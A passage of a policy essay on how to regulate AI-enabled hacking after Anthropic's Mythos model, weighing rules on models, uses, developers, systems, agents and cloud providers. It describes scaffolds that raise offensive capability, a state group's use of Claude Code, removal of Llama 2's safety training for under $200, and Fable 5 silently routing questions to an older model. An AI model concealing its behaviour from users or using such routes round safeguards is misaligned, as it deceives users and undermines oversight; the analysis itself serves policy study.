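| Duties on critical infrastructure | Operators of power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks | Continuously, before any attack |
| Software liability | Companies that sell software | After a loss, through the courts; earlier if the prospect of paying leads to safer products |
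| Patching duties | Software makers and the organisations that run their products | Between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it |
| Duties on deployers of agents | Whoever gives an AI agent access to tools or networks | Before the agent starts and while it runs |

Computer crime law is the simplest to apply to AI, though attackers are hard to find and arrest. Perault (2025) points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law governs how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The White House's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) includes a section on criminal enforcement.

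Operators of critical infrastructure can decide which machines to connect to the internet and how they would keep working after a break-in, whoever attacks them. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted red-teaming, or testing a system's defenses by attacking it, to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that cannot afford it. A legal duty alone would not achieve this. The Civitas Institute, a research institute in Texas, notes that divided ownership leaves operators unevenly prepared, and that many run old systems whose makers no longer support them. Those operators cannot comply with a duty to patch, and they need funding to isolate or replace the equipment instead.

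Software liability would shift some of the cost of a break-in to the company that sold the flawed product. No company can sell flawless code, so a court would have to decide which flaws a careful company would have found. AI could make that standard stricter, since a company would struggle to excuse missing a flaw that a cheap automated search would have revealed. Proving the cause of a loss may still be difficult when an intruder has combined flaws in different companies' products. Another problem is that the volunteers who maintain open-source software have no sales revenue to pay damages.

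A law could set deadlines for makers to issue patches and for operators to install them, which would address the kind of delay that followed the Mythos findings. Kapoor and Narayanan would also offer more bug bounties (payments to people who find and report flaws) and extend them beyond technology companies' products, though more reports help only if someone has time to act on them.

Whoever deploys an agent knows what it is for and which systems it can reach. A rule could require the deployer to limit the agent's permissions, keep logs and have a person approve risky actions. Financial regulators took a similar approach after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. They added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply and don't regulate how trading software is designed. Deployers of agents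 would still need the developer to tell them how the model tends to fail, which may be one reason why supporters of use-based rules often also support transparency requirements for developers.

### Disagreements among supporters

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguished a technology from its applications. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), his letter against California's SB 1047, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that inspecting the motor does not reveal whether the blender is safe, and that motor makers might stop making useful motors if they were liable for bombs. He objected in particular that the bill could make developers liable when someone used their models to cause great harm, such as $500 million in damage. In TIME, he added that a provider cannot determine what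 people do with its technology.

The comparison with motors fits an open-weight model better than a hosted one, because a company that hosts a model can monitor its use and switch it off, which a motor maker cannot do after selling a motor.

Mythos moved Ng somewhat closer to those who favour regulating models. In The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Ng called Executive Order 14409 "a reasonable compromise". Ng still expected better vulnerability detection to favour defenders in the long run, but saw a legitimate risk that attackers would find flaws before defenders had the resources to fix them. The order's voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government therefore seemed helpful to Ng, who continued to oppose holding developers unreasonably liable when other people misuse their models.

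Others object to approving models the way regulators approve drugs. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model has a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. Anderljung and colleagues make a similar point, that nobody can test a model for everything, but conclude that regulators should be more cautious before release. Which side this uncertainty favours depends on who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

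Investors in AI have emphasised the cost of compliance. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot" and says that a government that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters instead of asking every toolmaker to predict fraud. It adds that audits and impact assessments most burden start-ups, which a16z funds. Critics reply that some use-based rules can burden developers more than rules on models do. a16z also accepts some rules on models. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts punishing harmful uses first among nine aims, but also includes protection against catastrophic cyber risks and a national standard for model transparency.

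The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further. It opposes restraints on models and also opposes tiered access, in which some users get the full model before others, whether a regulator or a company sets the tiers. It argues that large, well-known firms get access first while smaller defenders wait. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, call Project Glasswing important but insufficient and say that restricting access might help in the short run. They also want government to fund and coordinate defence, whereas R Street puts more trust in the market. According to a summary on R Street's website, its senior fellow Adam Thierer argues that experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Someone could accept that test and still support a temporary restriction after Mythos.

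### Criminals who ignore the rules

Punishment fails to deter criminals who already ignore the law, and it comes after the harm. By the time the police arrest an extortion gang, a hospital may have lost its records. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, describes the choice as either making a product safe before release or punishing the company after something goes wrong. Thierer told Encode that the American approach to computing has been "ex-post and responsive". That approach looks inadequate if a single attack could shut down a power grid.

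Supporters of context-based rules can reply that only computer crime law depends on the attacker's fear of punishment. The other instruments bind hospitals, software companies and businesses that deploy agents, which regulators can identify and fine, and they work mostly before an attack. Once an operator has patched a flaw, nobody can use it against that machine, whether they have an American model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Hardening therefore helps against attackers whom no developer can cut off. Educated Guesswork, a security blog, argues that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical and recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* similarly predicts that monitoring by AI companies will matter less as more people run powerful models on their own machines.

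Hardening computer systems has made some kinds of attack uneconomic in the past, though it did not end computer crime. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, recalls how firewalls that were on by default closed off one common route into computers. The industry also abandoned insecure browser plugins such as Flash, and Microsoft added memory protections to Windows that made exploits less reliable and more expensive. Attackers then turned to ordinary features that businesses could not easily remove, such as scripts in office documents.

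Defenders also have an advantage when both sides have the same AI system. In R Street's example, a bank can scan its own source code and permanently repair the flaws it finds, while an attacker has to find one the bank has missed.

The example is less reassuring for organisations that are not banks. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defence to win eventually, especially for phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch. They expect cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems to take longer, and think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" first. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* is more pessimistic. It argues that protecting leading companies does not protect county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts, whose systems will stay unpatched for years.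 Narayanan and Kapoor say many of the same organisations are at real risk.

The reply is therefore a better response to the complaint that criminals ignore rules than to the complaint about time. A water utility that needs three years to replace its control system gains nothing from the replacement in the first two. This is a reason to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities in the meantime, if restricting models would actually slow it. A government could also regulate several stages at once, as the United States does in aviation, according to Lawfare.

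Kapoor and Narayanan also see a political obstacle to resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They think the US federal government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the executive can do it alone. The federal effort on cyber risk that they cited in May 2026 was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination. The executive order issued the next month told agencies to increase their defensive work.

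## The argument that rules on models are counterproductive

A person who would rather regulate deployers, software makers and criminals can still accept that a rule on models does some good. Some critics deny even this. They argue that rules on models leave everyone less secure than having no such rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. The risk of a cyberattack depends on the whole system, not on the model alone.
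2. Under a model-level rule, developers and regulators test and restrict only the model.
3. They will therefore allow dangerous systems that people build from permitted models, and block defensive uses of restricted models.
4. The rule also changes how attackers, defenders, companies and governments behave, and these changes do more harm than the rule prevents, so total risk rises.

The third step draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model cannot reliably tell attackers from defenders.

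The first three steps show only that a rule on models is incomplete. Suppose that intruders using AI would carry out 100 serious attacks a year without a rule. A rule that stops 20 of them is badly incomplete, but it still prevents 20 attacks. A critic who calls it counterproductive has to show that it also causes more than 20 new attacks or makes the remaining 80 much more damaging. Blocking defensive work could have that effect, since flaws that defenders miss stay open to attackers. But the critic still has to weigh that loss against the attacks prevented, and does so only in the fourth step.

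### Capability that does not come from the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain in detail why testing a model before release is not enough. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would be subject to rules on models, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Goemans also led the work on the safety case template for cyber risk.

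Much current policy assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. If so, a developer can measure those capabilities before release and add suitable safeguards. But people can also make a model more capable after its standard training has ended. The paper calls these improvements non-model gains and divides them into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

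Inference gain comes from spending more computing power when the model runs. The model can reason for longer about one problem or make many attempts in parallel. In the paper's cyber example, an agent scans many databases and tests many exploits. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD similarly relied on repeated attempts. Extra computing can also make up for a weaker model, within limits. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. This shows how a closed model's lead can shrink, though it isn't evidence about hacking in particular. An attacker who can get enough from an open-weight model doesn't need to jailbreak a closed one.

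Systems gain comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, further training for a narrow task, or a scaffold in which several agents work together. A defensive example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day. An offensive example is the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. Most products built on frontier models don't make them more dangerous in this way. But a good scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once its design is known, anyone can copy it.

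Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers do not have. An intelligence agency might give a model its secret collection of software vulnerabilities, or let it practise on a government-only cyber range. Few organisations hold such assets, so this is mainly a concern about states. Testers cannot easily estimate the gain without access to the assets.

These gains can combine. A group could build a better scaffold, run it thousands of times and supply it with secret vulnerabilities. The group would then get much more capability from the model than the developer saw in testing.

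The paper therefore supports the first step of the argument and gives some support to the second and third, but it does not support the fourth. Goemans and colleagues write that model-level governance "should be complemented rather than replaced", and propose additional measures aimed at systems, companies, agents and cloud services. They expect that rules on models may achieve less, relative to other measures, as non-model gains grow, but this does not imply that the rules would stop being beneficial.

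### Four ways a rule could raise risk

A critic who wants to show that a rule on models does net harm has four main routes, and each needs different evidence.

| Route | How risk would rise | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | People neglect other defences because a model has passed a test or regulators have restricted it | Governments or companies spent less on security, or patched more slowly, because of the rule |
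| Shift to unregulated models | Users move to models that nobody monitors | Attackers switched models after a restriction and then succeeded where a monitored service would have stopped them |
| Loss to defenders | Defenders lose a tool for which attackers have a substitute | Intruders exploited flaws that defenders would have fixed with the restricted model, and this did more damage than the restriction prevented |
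| Concentration of power | A few companies and agencies control the best models | The rule reduced the number of suppliers, and failures or abuses at those that remained did more damage as a result |

All of this evidence has to compare the risk with the rule to the risk without it. Showing that attackers changed models, for instance, is not enough. If a gang gives up an American model for an open-weight one that works equally well, the rule has achieved nothing, but the gang is no more dangerous than before. The switch raises risk only if it removes some protection, such as the American developer's chance to notice and close the gang's account.

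In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) suggests that the government gather basic facts before it imposes strict rules. It could count the zero-days each new model uncovers, record their severity, and check whether software makers patch them. It could also find out how well older and open-weight models find such flaws. These figures would help test the claims about substitution and defenders, but would be of little use for testing those about false assurance or concentration. Proponents of regulation also worry that a developer may publish dangerous weights while the government waits for the data.

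### The dispute over Fable 5

The claim that restricting a model helps attackers was made most prominently in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of a new model, Mythos 5, with safeguards that limited its answers on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans.

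On 14 June, a group of cybersecurity leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the directive. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* names Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, as the group's leader. The letter's more than 100 signatories said the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). This is a claim of net harm, but about one measure rather than model-level regulation in general. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, made the broader claim to SC Media that restricting access to advanced AI "does not reduce cyber risk" and creates an imbalance, because policies bind defenders but not attackers.

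Other experts quoted in the same week made weaker claims. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (WIRED, 2026) reports that Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consultancy TPO Group, thought it very short-sighted to assume that no competitor had matched Mythos or would. Bruce Schneier told the magazine that smaller and cheaper models could match its performance with more sophisticated prompting. If both are right, the directive was pointless, but neither remark shows that it made attacks more likely. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, asked whether a given restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer", which is the right test, though the answer can differ between restrictions.

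Uren's argument is also about ineffectiveness. Uren cites Niels Provos, a former Google engineer who used a scaffold with older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Uren concludes that keeping the newest models within an approved group for 90 days would probably achieve less than the government hoped.

The directive was an unusually harsh model-level rule. It deliberately cut off foreign defenders and, as a side effect, American ones, including the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing that had received Mythos 5. A requirement to test a model before release, or to check the identity of people who want its full cyber capability, would restrict defenders much less. The signatories therefore have a strong case against a shutdown but a much weaker one against testing.

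A year before Mythos, Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general version of the claim about defenders. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that automated tools for detecting vulnerabilities tend to favour defenders, and that trying to restrict the spread of these tools "would be counterproductive" unless that balance changed. By May 2026, they thought AI might change it, so they no longer take for granted the defenders' advantage on which their strongest statement depended.

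### Compute thresholds and false assurance

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise one common trigger for model-level rules, the amount of computing power used in training. The authors, at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, use the phrase "LLM Mirage" for the belief that the national security risks of AI grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models. (LLM stands for large language model.)

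They trace the belief to research showing that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and compute. Officials already knew how to control the export of physical goods, and they could count chips, so they moved easily from observing that frontier research needs a lot of compute to treating compute as a measure of danger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, cited cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as reasons for concern, but it identified the models to regulate by whether their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

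Gupta and Reddie argue that developers can get around such a threshold by using permitted hardware more efficiently, as Chinese companies did when they trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with American export controls. Developers can also build small systems for a single task. The Ukrainian military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, helps train a model to find radar and missile components in images of American and allied destroyers.

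Although the paper mentions cyber operations among the dangers, its examples of small specialised systems come from the battlefield. They show that a compute threshold can miss dangerous AI, but they are not evidence that small models are good at hacking. Such a threshold works better for a general-purpose model like Mythos Preview than for a drone targeting system.

Gupta and Reddie also raise a political objection, that governments can easily change compute thresholds for other reasons because the thresholds do not define the harm they are meant to prevent. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a framework that controlled exports of chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the administration allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved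 customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government never had to show that the danger had diminished, because it had never specified what the danger was.

The paper proposes replacing compute as the trigger for regulation with a definition of AI weaponization that covers both deliberate harmful use and the immediate capability to cause harm. A system that could generate zero-day exploits would qualify regardless of its developer's intentions. Regulators would apply the definition using regularly updated tests of dangerous capabilities. Mythos Preview would plausibly meet it. The paper therefore argues for a better trigger, which a government could use in a rule on models.

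Gupta and Reddie argue that the main strategic drawback of compute thresholds is false reassurance, since a limit that looks strict leaves other routes open. That reassurance leads to attacks only if somebody acts on it. For example, a hospital would have to postpone replacing an old system, or a legislature would have to cut a security budget, because it believed the government had dealt with dangerous AI.

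The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, comes closer to making that claim in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It calls the current approach to restricting models excessive and "likely counterproductive to security goals in the long run", arguing that restrictions take money, time and political attention that should go to patching and stronger infrastructure. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. But it does not say that the restrictions led to this proposal, which the administration could have made without them. It also allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

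Narayanan and Kapoor describe how false assurance could cause harm. If a country relies on keeping advanced models scarce, one technical breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could expose it to attacks it has not prepared for. The damage would be greater than if it had spent the intervening years on defence. This is a plausible argument against restricting models *instead of* improving security, but it has little force against a government that does both.

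### Concentration of power

The argument about concentration predates Mythos. In July 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard replied to Anderljung and colleagues' white paper with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which predicts that licensing and surveillance of models "will likely be ineffective or counterproductive".

Howard starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a model, a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. He argues that a government that insists on safe models will therefore end up restricting the public to limited services built on them, while the developers' staff keep full access to the models themselves. If AI becomes extremely powerful, others will try to get the same access by stealing a model, spending perhaps $100 million to train one, or finding a job at a developer or the licensing agency. The rich and the unscrupulous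 would then have the most powerful technology, and ordinary people could not use it to protect themselves.

Howard also argues that nobody can stop models from spreading. This seems to conflict with the fear that a few organisations will control them, but both claims can hold if controls stop law-abiding people and not thieves. More importantly for this debate, Howard is mostly worried about domination by a few powerful groups. A legislator could accept that danger as a good reason to reject licensing and still believe that licensing would reduce the number of cyberattacks. It would also be difficult to prove that a rule caused concentration, since Howard lists several forces that already favour large companies, including their data, their own chips and their use of AI to build better AI.

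*AI as Normal Technology* connects concentration more directly to security, arguing that when many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in that model can exploit it in all of them. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only employees of a few companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs. They think that, with limited exceptions, safety measures based on keeping AI scarce make the risks worse in the long run.

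Recent events offer some evidence of what a company can do when it controls access. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 redirected questions on sensitive subjects to an older model. Anthropic told users about the switch unless it suspected them of training another model on Fable 5's answers. Researchers objected that the company was misleading users and holding back open-source work. Anthropic apologised and made the hidden switches visible on 11 June, two days after the release. However, no law had required the company to hide them, and a transparency rule for developers might have prevented it from doing so.

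Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that restrictions will escalate. Because rivals and open-weight developers catch up within months, a government that wants to keep a capability scarce will need further powers, first over the publication of weights and eventually over ordinary access to capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. A legislature could partly address this concern by giving each restriction an expiry date, which would suit a policy whose stated purpose is to gain a few months.

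### Replies

Supporters of model-level rules can first dispute the second step, because testers don't have to examine a model on its own, and under the safety case template they already work on the scaffold too. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, since its absolute limit is increasingly hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most efforts to model AI risks would assess the whole system, including its tools and scaffold. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for this kind of analysis but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

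Even better testing may miss dangerous systems, because somebody may build a scaffold after release that no tester thought of. Stronger scaffolds will also push more models over any fixed threshold, so regulators would let fewer dangerous systems through but restrict more of the models that defenders want to use. Testing with good scaffolds therefore addresses the complaint that model-level rules miss dangerous systems, but somewhat strengthens the complaint that they hinder defence.

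Another reply is that a good scaffold is most useful with a good model. Goemans and colleagues expect simple aids to matter less as models improve, but think that complex scaffolds can bring increasing returns with highly capable models. They also acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If a scaffold raised a weak model's chance of breaking into a network from 1% to 5%, and a strong model's from 10% to 60%, restricting the strong model would also remove most of the danger from the scaffold.

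Even a 5% success rate could matter, because an attacker who tries a weak model against 100 networks can expect to break into about five of them. Goemans and colleagues similarly warn that more people will be able to achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the strongest systems still require a frontier model. Experiments would be needed to determine how far scaffolds can make up for a weaker model in practice.

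The last reply is that an incomplete rule can be worth having. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and that excluding either is unhelpful. A hosted model that refuses to build a finished exploit may stop an unskilled attacker even though it does not stop a government, and a delayed release can help defenders even if rivals catch up within the year.

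Whether a delay helps depends on how people use it. Schneier on Security accepts that a short delay could be useful if the world spent it agreeing on a response, but sees no institution that could organise one. Software companies can use the time to fix vulnerabilities without that agreement. Uren notes that Mozilla reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview.

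## Proposals to regulate the developer or the system instead

Some writers would regulate the company that develops a model, the company that builds a system around it, or several parties at once, rather than choosing between regulating models and regulating their use. A useful test of these proposals is a hypothetical firm with ten engineers that has never trained a model. The firm downloads an open-weight model, builds a scaffold that makes the model much better at finding vulnerabilities, and sells its findings to software makers. An intruder might buy, steal or copy the scaffold.

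### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper, and Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing it.

Their main example of a poorly targeted threshold is California's SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which performs better when given more time to reason, and a smaller model called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

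Training compute is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data or the compute used in failed training runs. States could decide differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the limit.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. That objection is weaker if a government body runs the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model.

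Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on use to be even more burdensome, because these apply to far more people. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a small business might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also say the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI, though a larger employer could have faced the same problem. The bill was about discrimination, so it is weak evidence of how burdensome a narrow rule on hacking would be.

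Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Much of American banking law applies to the bank as a whole, because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

One proposal would, as an illustration, cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. Some enacted laws use a developer's revenue for similar reasons. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators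 already have ways to deal with such arrangements, and the attempt would be obvious with so few firms involved.

The paper does not settle on one set of duties. The lightest rules would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities. Stricter rules might require them to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to bring in independent auditors before risky decisions. The strictest would subject them to licensing and constant inspection, like nuclear power plants.

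Even the disclosure duty could affect a developer with a cyber-capable system. The developer would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to raise capability substantially. Nobody would have to decide whether an old model with a new scaffold counted as a new model. The duty could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a rule on release would miss.

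Goemans and colleagues support regulating companies as a foundation for other measures. For example, a developer's internal policy might require a new review before the company gives a model much more time to reason or releases a scaffold that unlocks unexpected abilities. They concede that this approach works less well for open-weight models and decentralised development, that licences may protect established companies, and that compliance can become a formality.

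### Systems, agents and cloud services

The paper by Goemans and colleagues, cited above on non-model gains, proposes further layers of regulation. One of these, system governance, would apply to a company whose product is significantly more capable than the model inside it, such as the maker of an advanced coding assistant built on another developer's model. That company would test its product for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. Goemans and colleagues think this is especially important for coding or cybersecurity systems. The maker of a language-learning app would have no new duties. They concede that it would be hard to find the few relevant companies among a very large number.

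Those companies may also know too little about the model they use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give the businesses that build on them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but gives those businesses few ways to demand more detail. More detail would not solve everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using its model would differ between Frankfurt and London. A company that builds a hacking tool on someone else's model would therefore have to do much of the testing itself.

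Agent governance covers what people delegate to AI agents and how those agents deal with others, and it would mainly bind whoever deploys an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes technical ways to implement it. One is to link an agent to a person or company accountable for it. Another is a certificate stating which tools the agent can use and how much autonomy it has. An oversight layer would let a person intervene while the agent is working, and a rollback would undo some of its actions.

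Under such rules, a company that sent an agent to test a client's network might have to attach an identifier, so that the client could tell the agent from an intruder. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, which makes adoption a barrier. Oversight layers and rollbacks, by contrast, are useful even if few people adopt them. An intruder has no reason to attach an identifier, so the network's owner would have to recognise which traffic comes from agents and block every agent without one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a company can impose rules on all its own agents but can see and control much less once they deal with strangers' agents.

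Cloud governance would regulate the companies that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies protect model weights from theft, keep records of large customers' computing use, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper used President Biden's Executive Order 14110, then in force, as its case study and focused on frontier developers. It found that cloud companies could probably tell training from ordinary use of a model and measure the compute involved, but would need access to a customer's code and data to confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test.

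Goemans and colleagues consider how cloud companies might detect misuse of finished models. A provider could check customers' identities, scan some of their activity, and look for unusual computing patterns. Searching code for vulnerabilities is the paper's example of a task that is open to misuse and benefits from a lot of computing power. If a scan flagged possible misuse just as a customer's computing use jumped, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for the work.

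Supporters concede that having computing providers monitor their customers faces more obstacles than the other proposals. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Scanning on the necessary scale may not be lawful or commercially viable, and a search for vulnerabilities may use too little computing power to be noticed. Heim and colleagues add that without international agreement, customers could move to countries with less oversight.

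### Societal resilience

Because these layers will take time to build and will miss some dangers, Goemans and colleagues would add societal resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. This policy does not depend on identifying a dangerous model or its developer. Governments would organise and fund much of the work, while operators of essential services would prepare for attacks and practise restoring their systems.

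The paper's clearest example is the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers with robust screening. This adds a check before someone can turn a dangerous design into a physical weapon. A hacker, by contrast, can write and run an exploit without ordering anything from a supplier, so resilience against hacking has to come mostly from the targets. Britain's AI Security Institute has started a resilience programme that studies how people use AI, and its evidence could help governments decide what to protect first.

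Many governments are poorly prepared for this work. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Only around 40% had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents, restoring systems and learning from what happened. About a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers AI incidents in general, so a country could score badly and still have a competent cybersecurity agency.

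### Which proposals reach the small firm

The $1 billion trigger does not cover the firm. If the firm spends $2 million a year, a legislature would have to lower the trigger by a factor of 500 to include it, which would also cover many harmless start-ups.

The rule might still apply to the developer that published the model, if that developer spent enough and was within the government's reach. Before releasing the weights, the developer could be required to consider what others might build with them, but afterwards it would have no control over the firm. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. They propose sorting AI systems into three tiers and keeping the weights of the most capable tier from public download. That would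 help only if regulators had put the model in the top tier before its release.

System governance is the best fit. A regulator could compare how the model performs in an ordinary scaffold and in the firm's scaffold. If the difference was large, the firm would have to assess the danger and add safeguards, perhaps customer identity checks. But the regulator would first have to learn that the firm existed. Such firms are realistic. Goemans and colleagues cite several outside groups that have built systems for finding vulnerabilities, and say that actors with few resources have succeeded at this kind of work.

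Rules on agents have little effect on the firm while it examines source code on its own machines, because its software does not access anyone else's network. They become relevant if the firm sells an agent that tests live systems.

Heim and colleagues' cloud scheme would not cover the firm either, because it would apply to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests extending such schemes to companies that own their computers, but only above a threshold that a firm of ten people would be unlikely to reach. The monitoring Goemans and colleagues describe could cover smaller customers, though this firm could show a legitimate purpose.

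How far each kind of rule reaches therefore depends on what the firm does:

| What the firm does | Company rule | System rule | Agent rule | Cloud rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines code on rented computers | No | Yes | Hardly | Only if monitoring includes small customers |
| Examines code on its own computers | No | Yes, if the regulator finds the firm | Hardly | No |
| Sells an agent that tests live networks | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through the customer who deploys it | Only if the agent runs in the cloud |
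| Publishes the scaffold's code | No | At publication, but not over later copies | Only people who deploy copies | Only copies in the cloud |

Resilience measures would place no obligations on the firm in any of these cases. They would make the scaffold less useful to an intruder, because more of the flaws the scaffold found would already have patches. The firm could contribute to resilience by reporting flaws, provided that software makers acted on its reports.

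### Small companies and shared blame

Rules aimed at large developers can miss what small firms do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why watching a few companies once seemed enough. Better models required ever more chips and energy, so a government could see who was building them and roughly predict the results. A government can see much less when a small team makes an existing model more dangerous.

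Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread well beyond the leading developers. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the systems that would then exist behind the frontier. If the number of firms were manageable, a government could write a separate company rule for them. Otherwise, it might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would still regulate the largest developers, because the most advanced systems will bring risks of their own, and would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This is a good defence of company regulation as one part of the law, but relying on it as the main protection against hacking would leave out anyone who can build a strong scaffold cheaply.

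Adding more layers can make it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose a customer uses the firm's agent to break into a hospital. The model's developer could blame the firm for the scaffold, the firm could blame the customer for choosing the target, and the cloud company could say it only rented out computers. Each company might also have checked less because it assumed the others were checking.

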